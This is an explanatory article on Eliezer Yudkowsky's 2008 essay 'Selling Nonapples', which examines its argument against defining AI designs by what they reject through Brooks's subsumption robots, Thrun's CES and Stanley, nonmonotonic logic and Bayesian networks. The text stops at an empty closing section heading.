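# "Selling Nonapples": Yudkowsky's argument against defining AI approaches by what they reject

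## The post and its argument

*Selling Nonapples* is a short essay on AI design that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 13 November 2008. Yudkowsky argues that rejecting a design feature does not amount to proposing a design. An engineer who says that a system will be "asynchronous" or have "no central model" has ruled out one option but left nearly all the others open, and someone still has to choose among them. A nonapple is a proposal that names what it rejects but no particular alternative.

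A question about robotics prompted the essay. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture required so much more work from programmers than CES, an extension of C++ that Sebastian Thrun had written for robots. Subsumption controls a robot through layers of reflex-like modules, without a central world model or planner. Yudkowsky's explanation does not depend on anything specific to robots.

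### Place in the Sequences

Yudkowsky was posting almost every day at the time. His connected essays from this period, written mainly from 2006 to 2009, first for Overcoming Bias and then for the community site LessWrong, are known as the Sequences. The dated archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists "Lawful Uncertainty" on 10 November 2008, "Worse Than Random" on 11 November, "The Weighted Majority Algorithm" on 12 November and "The Nature of Logic" on 15 November. *Selling Nonapples* opens with a link to "Worse Than Random". The reading list in the AI Alignment Forum's *On Designing AI (Sequence)* omits "The Weighted Majority Algorithm" and places *Selling Nonapples* third of eight, between "Worse Than Random" and "The Nature of Logic".

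The posts just before "Selling Nonapples" make similar arguments. According to GreaterWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, "Lawful Uncertainty" argues that behaving randomly is the wrong response to a random situation, and "Worse Than Random" argues that a system which improves when its designers add randomness must have been doing worse than chance beforehand. In both, Yudkowsky denies that a system can work because order was removed from it. LessWrong's old index, *2008 Articles*, lists all three posts under "Futility of chaos".

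In 2015 Yudkowsky released *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited and reorganised selection of 333 essays, by the count in GreaterWrong's *Rationality*. The book's table of contents includes "Lawful Uncertainty" but not *Selling Nonapples*, "Worse Than Random" or "The Nature of Logic". A separate catalogue by riceissa, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, also lists *Selling Nonapples* among the posts left out.

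### The argument in four steps

The title comes from a parable about a wooden wagon that keeps catching fire. One of the workers excitedly declares that they must build the wagon from nonwood. When somebody asks what kind of nonwood, he barely hears the question and goes on proclaiming an era of nonwood wheels and axles. He also suggests that they sell nonapples, since people buy far more nonapples than apples. He is right about the sales, but that doesn't tell a merchant which goods to stock.

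Behind the parable is an argument with four steps, the last of which follows from the other three:

1. A useful architecture makes choices that the programmer would otherwise have to make.
2. It does so by narrowing the design space, the set of all designs that satisfy a given description.
3. The complement of a narrow class, meaning everything outside it, is usually vast.
4. So a bare rejection returns the choices to the programmer.

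Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a standard library of data structures. A programmer who uses one does not have to decide how to build a hash table (a structure for looking items up by key), because whoever wrote the library has already decided.

For the second, he turns to the Turing tarpit, programmers' name for a setting in which everything is possible and nothing is easy. The name refers to the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer, but only by using immense amounts of time and memory. Machine code is a practical example. Someone who writes raw ones and zeros can make the chip do anything it is capable of, but Yudkowsky roughly guesses that the work will take a thousand times as long, because the programmer must do everything a compiler normally does. A high-level language such as Python saves people that work but sometimes prevents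 them from doing what they want, and the savings and restrictions have the same origin.

In the third step, Yudkowsky pictures a "thingspace" in which every object is a point and every property a dimension. Apples form a compact cluster, while nonapples are scattered across every price, size and use. There are many kinds of wood, but a builder still learns far more from hearing that a material is "wood" than that it is "not wood", which could mean iron, straw or water.

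Yudkowsky concludes by criticizing subsumption, which he describes as not-synchronous, not-serial, not-centralized, not-knowledge-modelling and not-planning. He complains that "the lost structure is not replaced", so the programmer has to restore order by hand, choosing from all the remaining programs.

Some arithmetic shows how lopsided the two kinds of advice can be. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible designs for a system, all equally weighted, and that 10 of them have feature X. The instruction "use X" cuts the field from 1,000 to 10, a hundredfold reduction. Measured in bits, where one bit is a halving of the field, that is log₂(1,000/10), or about 6.6 bits of guidance. The instruction "avoid X" cuts the field from 1,000 to 990. It removes 1% of the designs and supplies log₂(1,000/990), or about 0.015 bits. Piling up rejections helps slowly. Five of them, each striking out a different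 group of 10, still leave 950 designs and come to 0.07 bits. A designer who worked by rejection alone, ten designs at a time, would need 99 rejections to arrive at the same ten designs that "use X" picks out at once. (The equal weighting is a simplification, and the blogger Scott Alexander's objection to the essay turns on it.)

The information a description provides in this calculation depends on the size of the class it leaves, not on whether it is worded negatively. If 990 of the 1,000 designs had contained X, "avoid X" would have provided 6.6 bits and "use X" almost none. "Odd" and "not even" pick out the same whole numbers, so either phrase halves the field. The essay can be misread as a rule against negative words because most of Yudkowsky's examples pair a negative name with an enormous class, but another of its enormous classes, "parallel processing", has no negation in its name.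 The test of whether a label is a nonapple is how much remains undecided once everybody has agreed to it.

### Inductive bias and the limits of narrowness

Yudkowsky calls this "strongly reminiscent of" the dilemma of inductive bias, and arguably a special case of it. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalise beyond the data it has seen. For example, there are 16 possible rules that give a yes or a no for each of four inputs. A learner that has seen the answers for three inputs has eliminated 14 of them, and the two that remain disagree about the fourth input, so without a further assumption the learner can only guess. A learner that assumes the answer is the same for every input needs only one example to predict the rest. If the assumption is true, it learns as fast as possible, but if the assumption is false, it will be wrong about at least one input it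 did not check.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the point. Averaged over all 16 rules, every method of predicting the fourth answer is right exactly half the time, so a method that beats chance on some rules must do worse than chance on others. In Yudkowsky's version, an assumption that speeds up learning in one environment must slow it down in another. He adds that the theorems do not rule out intelligence, because the real universe is a "low-entropy special case", far more orderly than a world drawn at random from all possible worlds, and assumptions that fit its order help with learning.

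An architecture is to a programmer roughly what an inductive bias is to a learner. "Asynchronous" would then be a very weak bias, compatible with nearly everything and helpful with hardly any of it. But the comparison also limits what the essay can show, because a strong assumption that doesn't match the environment is worse than a weak one. A narrow architecture can speed up the work without ensuring that the result is right, just as a builder who sticks to wood will quickly finish another wagon that will burn.

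The argument has a further gap, which came up in the post's comments during an exchange about linear models, the mathematical models in which effects simply add up. One commenter proposed that linear models are easy to work with because they occupy such a tiny part of the space of models. Another, gjm, replied that they are tractable because vector spaces have convenient properties, and that they are rare because a class with many convenient properties has to meet many conditions. Another set of models could be just as sparse and have none of that convenience. gjm is right, and the same is true of programs. Requiring every program to contain a prime number of characters would shrink the design space enormously without helping programmers. The second step of the argument therefore needs a restriction that also provides ready-made answers, as the hash table does. Yudkowsky's description of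 CES meets this condition, since he credits the language with adding structure that programmers can use, but he tends to write as if narrowing the space were enough.

### "Parallel" and "asynchronous"

The third step is a claim about sizes, which Yudkowsky applies to two labels. The claim holds for "parallel processing", which he writes is a much larger space than "serial processing" because serial processing is the special case in which the number of processors equals 1. On that definition "parallel" excludes nothing, so in the terms of the example above it is worth zero bits. In the more usual sense of two or more processors, the word excludes only the single-processor case and still carries almost no information. Either way, the programmer has to decide how many processors there will be, how to divide the work among them, what memory they share and how to recombine their results, none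 of which comes up with a single processor.

Yudkowsky takes "asynchronous" literally, as "not synchronous". Synchronous processes run or communicate by a shared clock or in a fixed order of steps, which is one specific way to keep them from interfering with each other. A designer who discards synchrony still needs some other way to prevent interference.

Several readers replied that programmers do not use the word "asynchronous" so loosely. One of them, Venu, saw no underspecification at all, since a process looks for messages whenever it is convenient, much as people check their mailboxes. Another agreed with the essay's general point but thought the example was a bad one, because in practice "asynchronous" refers to a fairly specific way of programming rather than to everything that is not synchronous. They seem to be right about usage. If the word refers to a known set of techniques,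 such as mailboxes and message queues, then it is a negative name for a small class, and the complaint about nonapples does not apply. It is less clear how small the class is, because Venu's mailbox only determines how a process receives a message, and the designer needs another rule for what the process should do when two messages carry contradictory orders.

Commenters also disagreed about whether synchronous or asynchronous communication is more general. The commenter mkehrt argued that synchronous communication is, because a programmer can make synchronous modules communicate asynchronously by adding a module between them as a mailbox, but cannot build synchronous messages from asynchronous ones alone. On this view, synchronous communication includes asynchronous communication, whereas wood and nonwood have nothing in common. The commenter wnoise, who had worked on designs for asynchronous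 hardware, replied that each kind can reproduce the other. Asynchronous design synchronises explicitly where needed, and it can reproduce a fully synchronous system, at some loss of efficiency, by making every part wait for a central clock unit. Mkehrt then allowed that the disagreement was partly about definitions, since a system with no synchronising mechanism could not do this, but maintained that Yudkowsky was wrong to imply that choosing synchronous communication is more limiting.

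The restated objection is sound about what finished systems can do. If synchronous messages plus a mailbox can reproduce asynchronous ones, then choosing synchronous messages rules out no asynchronous behaviour. The objection is less damaging to the argument about design space, because what a system can simulate is separate from what a programmer still has to decide. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other machine but leaves every design decision to the programmer, which is why Yudkowsky brings up the tarpit. Still, mkehrt's point requires more careful wording of the second step. A good architecture reduces the number of decisions a programmer must make before anything works, and it may do so while leaving every eventual behaviour achievable with enough effort. When Yudkowsky calls synchrony "a very strong constraint" on communicating processes, he conflates reducing those decisions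 with restricting what the system can eventually do.

### Reversed stupidity

The essay's argument differs from that of Yudkowsky's earlier "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" (12 December 2007), though readers sometimes take it for a restatement and both titles suggest a warning against doing the opposite of whatever has failed. The earlier essay is about evidence. According to GreaterWrong's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, faulty reasoning does not yield "antitrue" conclusions that one could negate to get the truth. Yudkowsky's example, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011), is flying saucers, which many embarrassing people believe in. Their belief would count against the existence of aliens only if such cults were less likely to arise in a world with aliens than in one without, for instance because the aliens suppressed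 them.

The two mistakes can occur separately. "Are there aliens?" is a yes-or-no question, so "no" is a specific answer, but a person who says no because the believers are silly has still reasoned badly. In the wagon yard, the other mistake can occur alone. Suppose careful tests have shown that wood is unfit for wagons. The worker who rejects wood is then right, and he isn't inferring anything from anyone's stupidity, but rejecting wood doesn't give him another material to build with.

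Yudkowsky grants the worker that wood may well not be the best building material, and asks only for a specific replacement, such as iron. He made the same concession about asynchronous systems when a commenter, Trevor Blake, pointed out that markets have no central processor and seem to work. Yudkowsky replied that so large a space of course contains good designs, and added, "If you can find them, more power to you."

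## Brooks's robots and Thrun's programming language

Subsumption began as a proposal for dividing up the work of building a robot. As Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the dominant view among AI researchers in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts: a sensing system that turned raw sonar or video data into a model of the world, a planner, and a system that carried out the plan.

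In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks objected that every link in this chain has to exist before the robot can do anything, and that changing one link often forces changes in its neighbours. He also wanted a robot that could pursue several goals at once, cope with failing sensors and take on more processors as its abilities grew. He therefore divided the problem by what the robot does in the world instead of by stages of processing.

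### How Allen worked

Brooks's first example was a robot known as Allen, about 30 inches tall and 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors and two cameras. Most of its computing took place on a separate machine that it reached by radio. Brooks planned the control system as eight "levels of competence", each of which includes the ones before it:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects.
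- Level 1: wander around without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.
- Level 4: notice changes in the surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and modify plans accordingly.

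The builder first makes a complete robot that achieves level 0, debugs it thoroughly, and then never alters it. The next layer can read data from the first and inject data into it, but the first continues to run as before. If a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower layer still controls the robot, at a lower level of competence.

Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks added a few variables for storing data. Depending on its state, a module sends a message, updates a variable, tests its data to choose the next state, or waits for a message or a timer. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module he had written. The modules send messages along fixed wires, share no memory and do not acknowledge what they receive. Each input holds only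 the latest message, so a new message replaces an unread one. Brooks reports that this happened "quite often".

At level 0, a module called Sonar turns sensor readings into a map of obstacles around the robot. Feelforce treats each obstacle as repelling the robot with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a heading to Turn, which rotates the robot and passes the command on to Forward. Meanwhile, Collide stops the robot if the map shows an obstacle directly ahead.

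Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which combines that heading with the push from the obstacles. Runaway and Avoid can now both send commands to Turn, and Brooks uses suppression to choose between them. An extra wire from Avoid ends at Turn's input, and a message on that wire replaces the one from Runaway and blocks further messages from Runaway for a fixed time. He also uses inhibition, in which the extra wire ends at a module's output and a message on it blocks the module's messages for a fixed time without replacing them.

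Both mechanisms appear at level 2. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook inhibits Wander and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Pathplan then sends headings towards the end of the corridor. These headings suppress the wandering but pass through Avoid, so the robot keeps steering around obstacles.

Brooks let the robot roam a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours. With level 0 alone, it found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing, though Brooks concedes that the people around it had been careful to move slowly. With level 2 added, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal. Level 2 was unfinished and used a sonar-based corridor finder in place of the planned stereo vision.

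Sonar errors sometimes led the robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove forward until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. Avoid then treated the remaining motion as too small to act on, and the robot stopped. Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and began a new search. This recovery depended on a threshold in one layer and a timer in another, and no module represented the fact that the goal was unreachable.

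### Did subsumption replace what it removed?

In *Selling Nonapples*, Yudkowsky complains about interactions like this one. His example is an insect-like robot that lifts its leg higher when the leg hits something, without modelling the obstacle or planning a way around it. Someone has to decide to add that reflex and make sure it works with all the others, which gets harder with every module. As he understood it, commercial systems rarely used subsumption because it was "nearly impossible to program".

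A commenter supported him with the example of ants. Evolution spent millions of years assembling the rules that ants follow, and the whole collection is very complicated even though each rule is simple. A programmer who notices only that each rule is simple may wrongly expect similar results from a few simple rules of his own.

Three of Yudkowsky's five negatives fit the 1986 design, since Brooks's modules ran asynchronously and in parallel, and he saw no need for a central control module. The other two, "not-knowledge-modelling" and "not-planning", do not fit. Brooks put maps and routes at level 3 and plans for changing the world at level 6, and among his starting principles he described map making as "of crucial importance". Even the unfinished Allen had a map of nearby obstacles and a simple path planner. Brooks rejected routing all the robot's behaviour through a single model and a single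 planner. However, the higher levels existed only on paper, and Yudkowsky was describing the wider programme that Brooks called "nouvelle AI", in which intelligence emerges from a system's interaction with its environment.

The list also leaves out everything that Brooks added. A team that agrees on subsumption has settled how to divide the work, in what order to build the parts, what a module is, how modules communicate and which layer takes priority when two conflict. Suppression is even the kind of specific replacement for synchrony that Yudkowsky asks for. Yudkowsky mentions that Brooks wrote a programming language with facilities for finite state machines and asynchronous messages, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own statement that subsumption does not replace the structure it removes.

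Still, subsumption leaves the programmer to choose the modules, wires, thresholds and timers. It also provides no general method for combining sensors whose readings conflict. Brooks saw an advantage in being able to partly ignore this problem, since different layers could use different sensors for their own purposes. He pointed to pigeons, which have more than four independent ways of finding their direction and do not seem to combine them. Instead, one tends to dominate, depending on the conditions.

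### What CES supplied

Sebastian Thrun took the opposite view of sensors. His "central conjecture" in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* (2000) was that a robot that represents its own uncertainty and acts on it will do better than one that does not. He expected the advantage to be largest where sensors are limited or noisy and the surroundings change.

According to *Selling Nonapples*, CES (short for "C++ for Embedded Systems") supports this approach in three ways. A variable can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number. The language can tune numerical parameters automatically by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step in the direction that reduces the error. And a programmer can leave a gap in the code for the system to fill from training examples.

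An example shows why the first of these is useful. Suppose one sensor puts an obstacle 10 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a second puts it 12 metres away with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which gives weights of 1 and ¼. The result is (10 + 3)/1.25 = 10.4 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's. With suppression, the robot would act on one reading and discard the other.

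Yudkowsky adds an example from Thrun's criticisms of subsumption. Two places in a hallway can look nearly identical, and a robot can tell them apart only by reasoning about how it got there. A distribution over possible positions keeps track of that history. A subsumption module could store it too, since Allen already had a module that added up the robot's movements, but the programmer would have to work out how to do it.

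*Selling Nonapples* reports that Thrun wrote a program for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, and that the robot needed less than two hours of training. He also cut a 5,000-line program for localisation, or working out where a robot is, to 52 lines. Yudkowsky quotes Thrun as saying that comparable systems usually need "at least two orders of magnitude more code", which for the mail robot would mean at least 13,700 lines.

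The inventor of the language made both comparisons, and neither is with a subsumption robot. The sentence Yudkowsky quotes does not identify the comparable systems, and the localisation figure compares two versions of the same algorithm. Allen did not deliver mail, and Brooks gives no total line count for it, although he prints the definition of the Avoid module, which takes about a dozen lines of Lisp plus three functions. The numbers are good evidence that CES saved its inventor a lot of work, as the first step of the essay's argument would predict, but they don't show that subsumption made the other programs long.

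### How Stanley won

Yudkowsky's other evidence is Stanley, the driverless Volkswagen with which Thrun's team won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle covered more than 5% of the course. In 2005, five of the 23 vehicles finished, and Stanley was the fastest at 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006).

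A reader of the blog post asked whether the team had written Stanley's software in CES or a successor. Thrun and colleagues describe the software in detail, including the operating system and the communication toolkit, but as the reader noted, they never mention CES. Stanley's victory is therefore evidence for probabilistic methods in robotics, but it does not show whether CES makes programmers more productive.

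The evidence for the methods is strong. Stanley's lasers scanned the ground ahead, and the simplest way to find obstacles was to look for nearby points that differed in height by more than a threshold such as 15 centimetres. But an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall, and this test wrongly marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The team found that the error grew with the time between two scans. They modelled that growth and had Stanley mark an obstacle only when the probability of a real height difference exceeded a set level. After they tuned the model on ground a human had driven over, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked fell to 0.002%.

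Machine learning also helped the car see farther. The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which limited the safe speed to 25 miles per hour. Stanley learned what drivable ground looked like to its camera by using ground the lasers had already found drivable, and it could then often see 70 metres ahead. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera, Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes to finish and might have lost to Sandstorm, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University.

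Stanley's architecture is more awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. He writes that "asynchronous parallel decentralized programs are harder to write", but the winning program was asynchronous, parallel and largely decentralised. It had about 30 modules, each running at its own pace, with no master process or synchronising mechanism.

| Feature | Allen (1986) | Stanley (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | No: modules run independently and messages can disappear | No: modules run at their own pace and all data carry timestamps |
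| Serial | No: the design is parallel | No: about 30 modules run in parallel |
| Centralised | No central control module | No master process, but a central server for parameters |
| World model | A map of nearby obstacles, with fuller maps planned | Terrain maps and an estimate of the car's position and motion |
| Planning | A simple path planner, with more planned | A path planner that runs ten times a second |

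Stanley and Allen have the same answer in the first two rows and nearly the same in the third, so those features cannot explain why one approach did better than the other. The robots differ in the quality of their models and in what their designers used in place of synchrony. Stanley's modules stamped every piece of data with the time, so that a module combining several sources could allow for their ages. This is also a specific replacement for synchrony, though it could fail. During the race the laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, and the resulting timestamp errors put phantom obstacles on the map. Four of the incidents caused a significant swerve, and in one the car briefly drove on the bank at the side of the road.

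Yudkowsky recalled Thrun saying that the key to winning was to integrate many sensors through a common representation of uncertainty. This is true of how the car estimated its position, where a single filter combined satellite positioning, a satellite compass, motion sensors and wheel measurements 100 times a second. Other parts of Stanley worked more simply. Three modules each recommended a speed, and the car used the lowest. After hitting a rut, it slowed down and then gradually sped up, so that it would hit any further ruts more gently. Thrun and colleagues admit that this rule "may appear odd" but found it highly effective. The rule is much like the reflex of lifting a leg after hitting a block, with settings learned from a human driver.

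The race was also an easy test of planning, because it did not require the long-range planning that Brooks had left for his higher levels. Two hours before the start, the organisers gave each team a list of 2,935 waypoints marking the course, so Stanley did not need to plan a route and its planner mostly steered around nearby obstacles. Maps still clearly mattered, because a car that only followed the waypoints would probably not have got through the narrowest mountain pass.

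### Working robots as evidence

In the comments on *Selling Nonapples*, several readers defended subsumption by pointing to robots that used it. One of them, Venu, argued that it must be a real architecture if people had built robots with it. Yudkowsky replied that almost any AI idea can be made to work on a few examples, and that the "deadly words" are "now we just have to scale it up". Another commenter thought subsumption was still popular with students and hobbyists, and Yudkowsky answered that they were only repeating other people's toy examples.

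His reply misses Venu's point. Whether subsumption is an architecture depends on how much it specifies, and Brooks's paper is enough to answer that, even if every subsumption robot since has been a toy. But the reply is a good argument about how far subsumption can go, because by 1986 Brooks had completed only two of his eight levels and part of a third, and had not yet built the hardest ones.

A commenter called Shane had better evidence, from a robotics researcher who had led a German team to victory in the robot soccer world cup. When Shane asked him about subsumption, the researcher said that people liked it because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that as far as he knew all the top teams were using it at the time. This account is second-hand and undated, but it contradicts the claim that subsumption is nearly impossible to program. It also comes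 from a competition, the kind of test Yudkowsky admired in the Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky replied that he would treat his own information as unstable until he had more evidence, and suggested that subsumption might work "for a Roomba but not automated vehicles".

Yudkowsky himself raised the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by Brooks's company iRobot, as a counterexample. He understood that it used subsumption, and he acknowledged that it had no doubt made more money than the Grand Challenge paid out. The Roomba sold in large numbers, so it is more than a laboratory demonstration. But it has only one task, and a fairly easy one, since bumping into a chair leg does no harm. Its success therefore fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that subsumption suits simple robots better than cars.

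Later designers could combine Brooks's approach with planning. Thrun and colleagues relate Stanley's software to the three-layer architecture that Gat describes, although Stanley had no long-term symbolic planner. In that architecture, fast feedback loops control the robot from moment to moment, a middle layer selects which loops to run, and a slower layer makes plans. The robot can react at once, as Brooks wanted, and still have the model and planner that he had made less central.

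Behaviour trees, which roboticists borrowed from video games, generalise Brooks's priority rule. A "fallback" node tries its branches in a fixed order and moves to the next only when the previous one fails. If the first branch were corridor-following and the second wandering, a robot like Allen would wander only when it had no corridor to follow. Suppression has much the same effect in Brooks's wiring. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, so the programmer can also write a task with several steps.

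## Nonmonotonic logic, Bayesian networks and neural networks

"Nonmonotonic logic" sounds like a nonapple, since the name only denies a property. *Selling Nonapples* does not discuss it, but Yudkowsky criticised it two days later in "The Nature of Logic". He does not criticise "non-Bayesian", another negative name common in AI, in either essay, but it is also a useful test of his argument.

### Why AI researchers wanted retractable conclusions

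Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else anyone discovers. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic. Someone who hears a burglar alarm suspects a burglar, but drops the suspicion on learning that an earthquake has just shaken the house.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this difference in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions and their effects in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a program needed default assumptions that an event leaves most things unchanged (the frame problem) and that an action will succeed once a few essential conditions hold (the qualification problem). Classical deduction cannot justify either assumption unless someone lists every possible exception in advance.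 In 1979 McCarthy considered using probabilities instead but did not think they addressed the real difficulty.

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed treating such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His default rules have three parts, which for the alarm would be:

- Prerequisite: the alarm is sounding.
- Justification: there is no earthquake.
- Consequent: there is a burglary.

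A reasoner who accepts the prerequisite may accept the consequent as long as the justification is consistent with the reasoner's other beliefs. The reasoner doesn't have to prove that there was no earthquake. If the radio then reports one, the justification fails and "burglary" no longer follows.

### Is nonmonotonic logic a nonapple?

In "The Nature of Logic", Yudkowsky objects that logic is unsuited to this. Each step of a logical proof preserves truth, so an engineer checking a computer chip can trust a chain of a million steps. The method depends on premises that are almost perfectly reliable. If each step had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a ten-step argument would be sound 99% of the time, but a thousand-step argument only 37%.

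Logic also lets a reasoner forget how a statement was proved, and Yudkowsky thinks this causes trouble in the alarm example. If the police have seen the burglar, news of an earthquake should not cancel the belief in a burglary, so the reasoner has to remember where the belief came from. He concludes that researchers were trying to do something in the style of logic that was unlike "the actual nature of logic as math", and that this created huge problems for years.

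Reiter's system handles this case. The police report puts "burglary" among the facts, so news of an earthquake blocks the default rule but doesn't remove the fact. The system also doesn't alter finished proofs. The conclusions that follow from a given set of facts and rules never change, and the reasoner retracts a conclusion only when it moves to a different set of facts.

David Israel had made a similar objection in 1980. He argued that inference is nonmonotonic but logic is not, and that the new systems confused the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these systems have uses besides guiding what someone should believe, such as planning and interpreting stories, and that the best of them share many formal properties with classical logic.

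Default logic does have serious problems, but they are more specific than the one Yudkowsky describes. Suppose the police search the house and find no burglary while the alarm is still sounding. If the rule applies, it produces a contradiction, and since nothing is consistent with a contradiction, the rule should not apply. If the rule doesn't apply, nothing rules out the absence of an earthquake, so it should apply. The theory therefore has no "extension", Reiter's term for a stable set of beliefs that the facts and rules support. The programmer can repair this rule by adding "burglary" to its justification.

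Default logic also fails at reasoning by cases. If Smith is either Amish or Quaker, and both groups are normally pacifist, default logic still cannot conclude that Smith is a pacifist, because the rule for each group applies only if Smith is known to belong to that group.

McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, can draw that conclusion. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy set out to formalise how people jump to the conclusion that the only things with a property are the ones they know have it. In the usual method, a programmer writes "if the alarm sounds and nothing is abnormal, there is a burglary" and "an earthquake is abnormal". The logic then considers only the situations with as little abnormality as the facts allow. If the only fact given is that the alarm sounded, all of these situations include a burglary. Once the programmer adds an earthquake, only some do, so the logic doesn't conclude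 either way.

Default logic and circumscription are therefore exact systems, even though they are named for a property they lack. Their rules are precise enough for a logician to prove what follows from them, including where they go wrong. The label "nonmonotonic logic" specifies much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes it as covering a family of frameworks, and two researchers who have agreed only to use one of them may still disagree about whether Smith is a pacifist.

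A system can be specific and still give bad answers, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 with the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires at a victim. By default, the program treats loaded guns as staying loaded and living people as staying alive, but one of those defaults must fail. People assume that the shot kills the victim. The nonmonotonic logics of the time also allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait, because they treated the two exceptions as equally abnormal. They could not represent which events cause which. The philosopher John Pollock made a broader complaint in his *Defeasible Reasoning*. He called AI's theories "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve" because they could not accommodate all the kinds of retractable reasoning that people use.

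However, probability is not always the right standard of comparison. In a tutorial on default logic, Antoniou points out that a reasoner may sensibly adopt a default that is not the most probable conclusion if a different choice could lead to disaster. His example is the presumption of innocence. A court presumes the accused innocent until there is evidence to the contrary, and would do so even if most defendants were guilty.

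The most practical method to come out of the field is answer set programming, which grew out of work by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz in the late 1980s. A programmer writes rules such as "burglary if alarm and not earthquake", where "not" means that the program cannot derive an earthquake, and a solver searches for stable sets of conclusions. Given an alarm, the solver returns "alarm, burglary". If the programmer adds an earthquake, it returns "alarm, earthquake" instead. Programmers use the method for problems with many interacting constraints, such as scheduling. One group used it to build a tool that works out how to operate the Space Shuttle's thrusters after several parts have failed. This success is narrower than the common-sense reasoning McCarthy wanted, but the method saves programmers work, which the first step of Yudkowsky's argument requires of an architecture.

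### The alarm as a Bayesian network

Yudkowsky prefers to model the alarm with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and conditional probabilities that a program can use to compute updated beliefs. Suppose that on a given night a burglary has a 1% chance and an earthquake an independent 2% chance, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them occurs. The graph has an arrow from each cause to the alarm.

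The chance that neither cause occurs is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.0298. Every burglary sets it off, so the chance of a burglary given the alarm is 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that alone would have set off the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary and the chance of one returns to 1%.

The program can do this without a central controller. The earthquake node sends the alarm node the probability of an earthquake, 2%. Once the alarm sounds, the alarm node sends the burglary node the probability of hearing the alarm if there is a burglary, which is 1, and if there is not, which is 0.02. The burglary node multiplies these by its starting probabilities, getting 0.01 and 0.0198, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which again gives a 34% probability of burglary. After an earthquake is reported, the alarm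 node's two numbers both become 1, and the probability of burglary returns to 1%.

Each node communicates only with its neighbours. In a network without loops, the nodes can work in parallel, exchange messages in any order and still settle on the correct probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "parallel, asynchronous, decentralized algorithm" that is provably correct. He had complained about the same three properties in subsumption, so he cannot have thought them defects in themselves. In a Bayesian network, the programmer also has a rule for what each message contains and what the receiving node does with it.

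The graph narrows the design space too. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. If no variable in the network has more than three direct causes, the programmer needs at most 240 numbers. This reduction comes from the missing arrows. Each one is an assumption that two variables have no direct connection, so a network that leaves out a real connection can give wrong answers.

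For this alarm, the network is clearly better than Reiter's rule. The rule leads us to conclude that there is a burglary, although an earthquake is twice as likely. But if the chance of an earthquake were 1 in 10,000, the alarm would raise the chance of a burglary to 99%, and the rule would be a good approximation that needs no numbers. Logicians later made this connection exact. Ernest Adams had developed a logic in which "if p, normally q" means that q is almost certain given p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor noticed that its axioms match the conditions for a large class of nonmonotonic logics that includes circumscription. But most real defaults, such as "birds fly", are nowhere near that certain.

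"Non-Bayesian" is a much less informative label than "nonmonotonic", because the methods it covers do not even address the same problem. Certainty factors, which the medical program MYCIN used in the 1970s, score how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, and two supporting scores of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. Fuzzy logic handles vagueness, so a man can be "tall" to degree 0.6 even when everybody knows his exact height. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reasoner assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. If a witness who is 60% reliable reports a burglary, the reasoner can assign 0.6 to "burglary" and leave 0.4 on "burglary or no burglary". Each method is as specific as a Bayesian network, but somebody who promises a "non-Bayesian" system has not chosen any of them.

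### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

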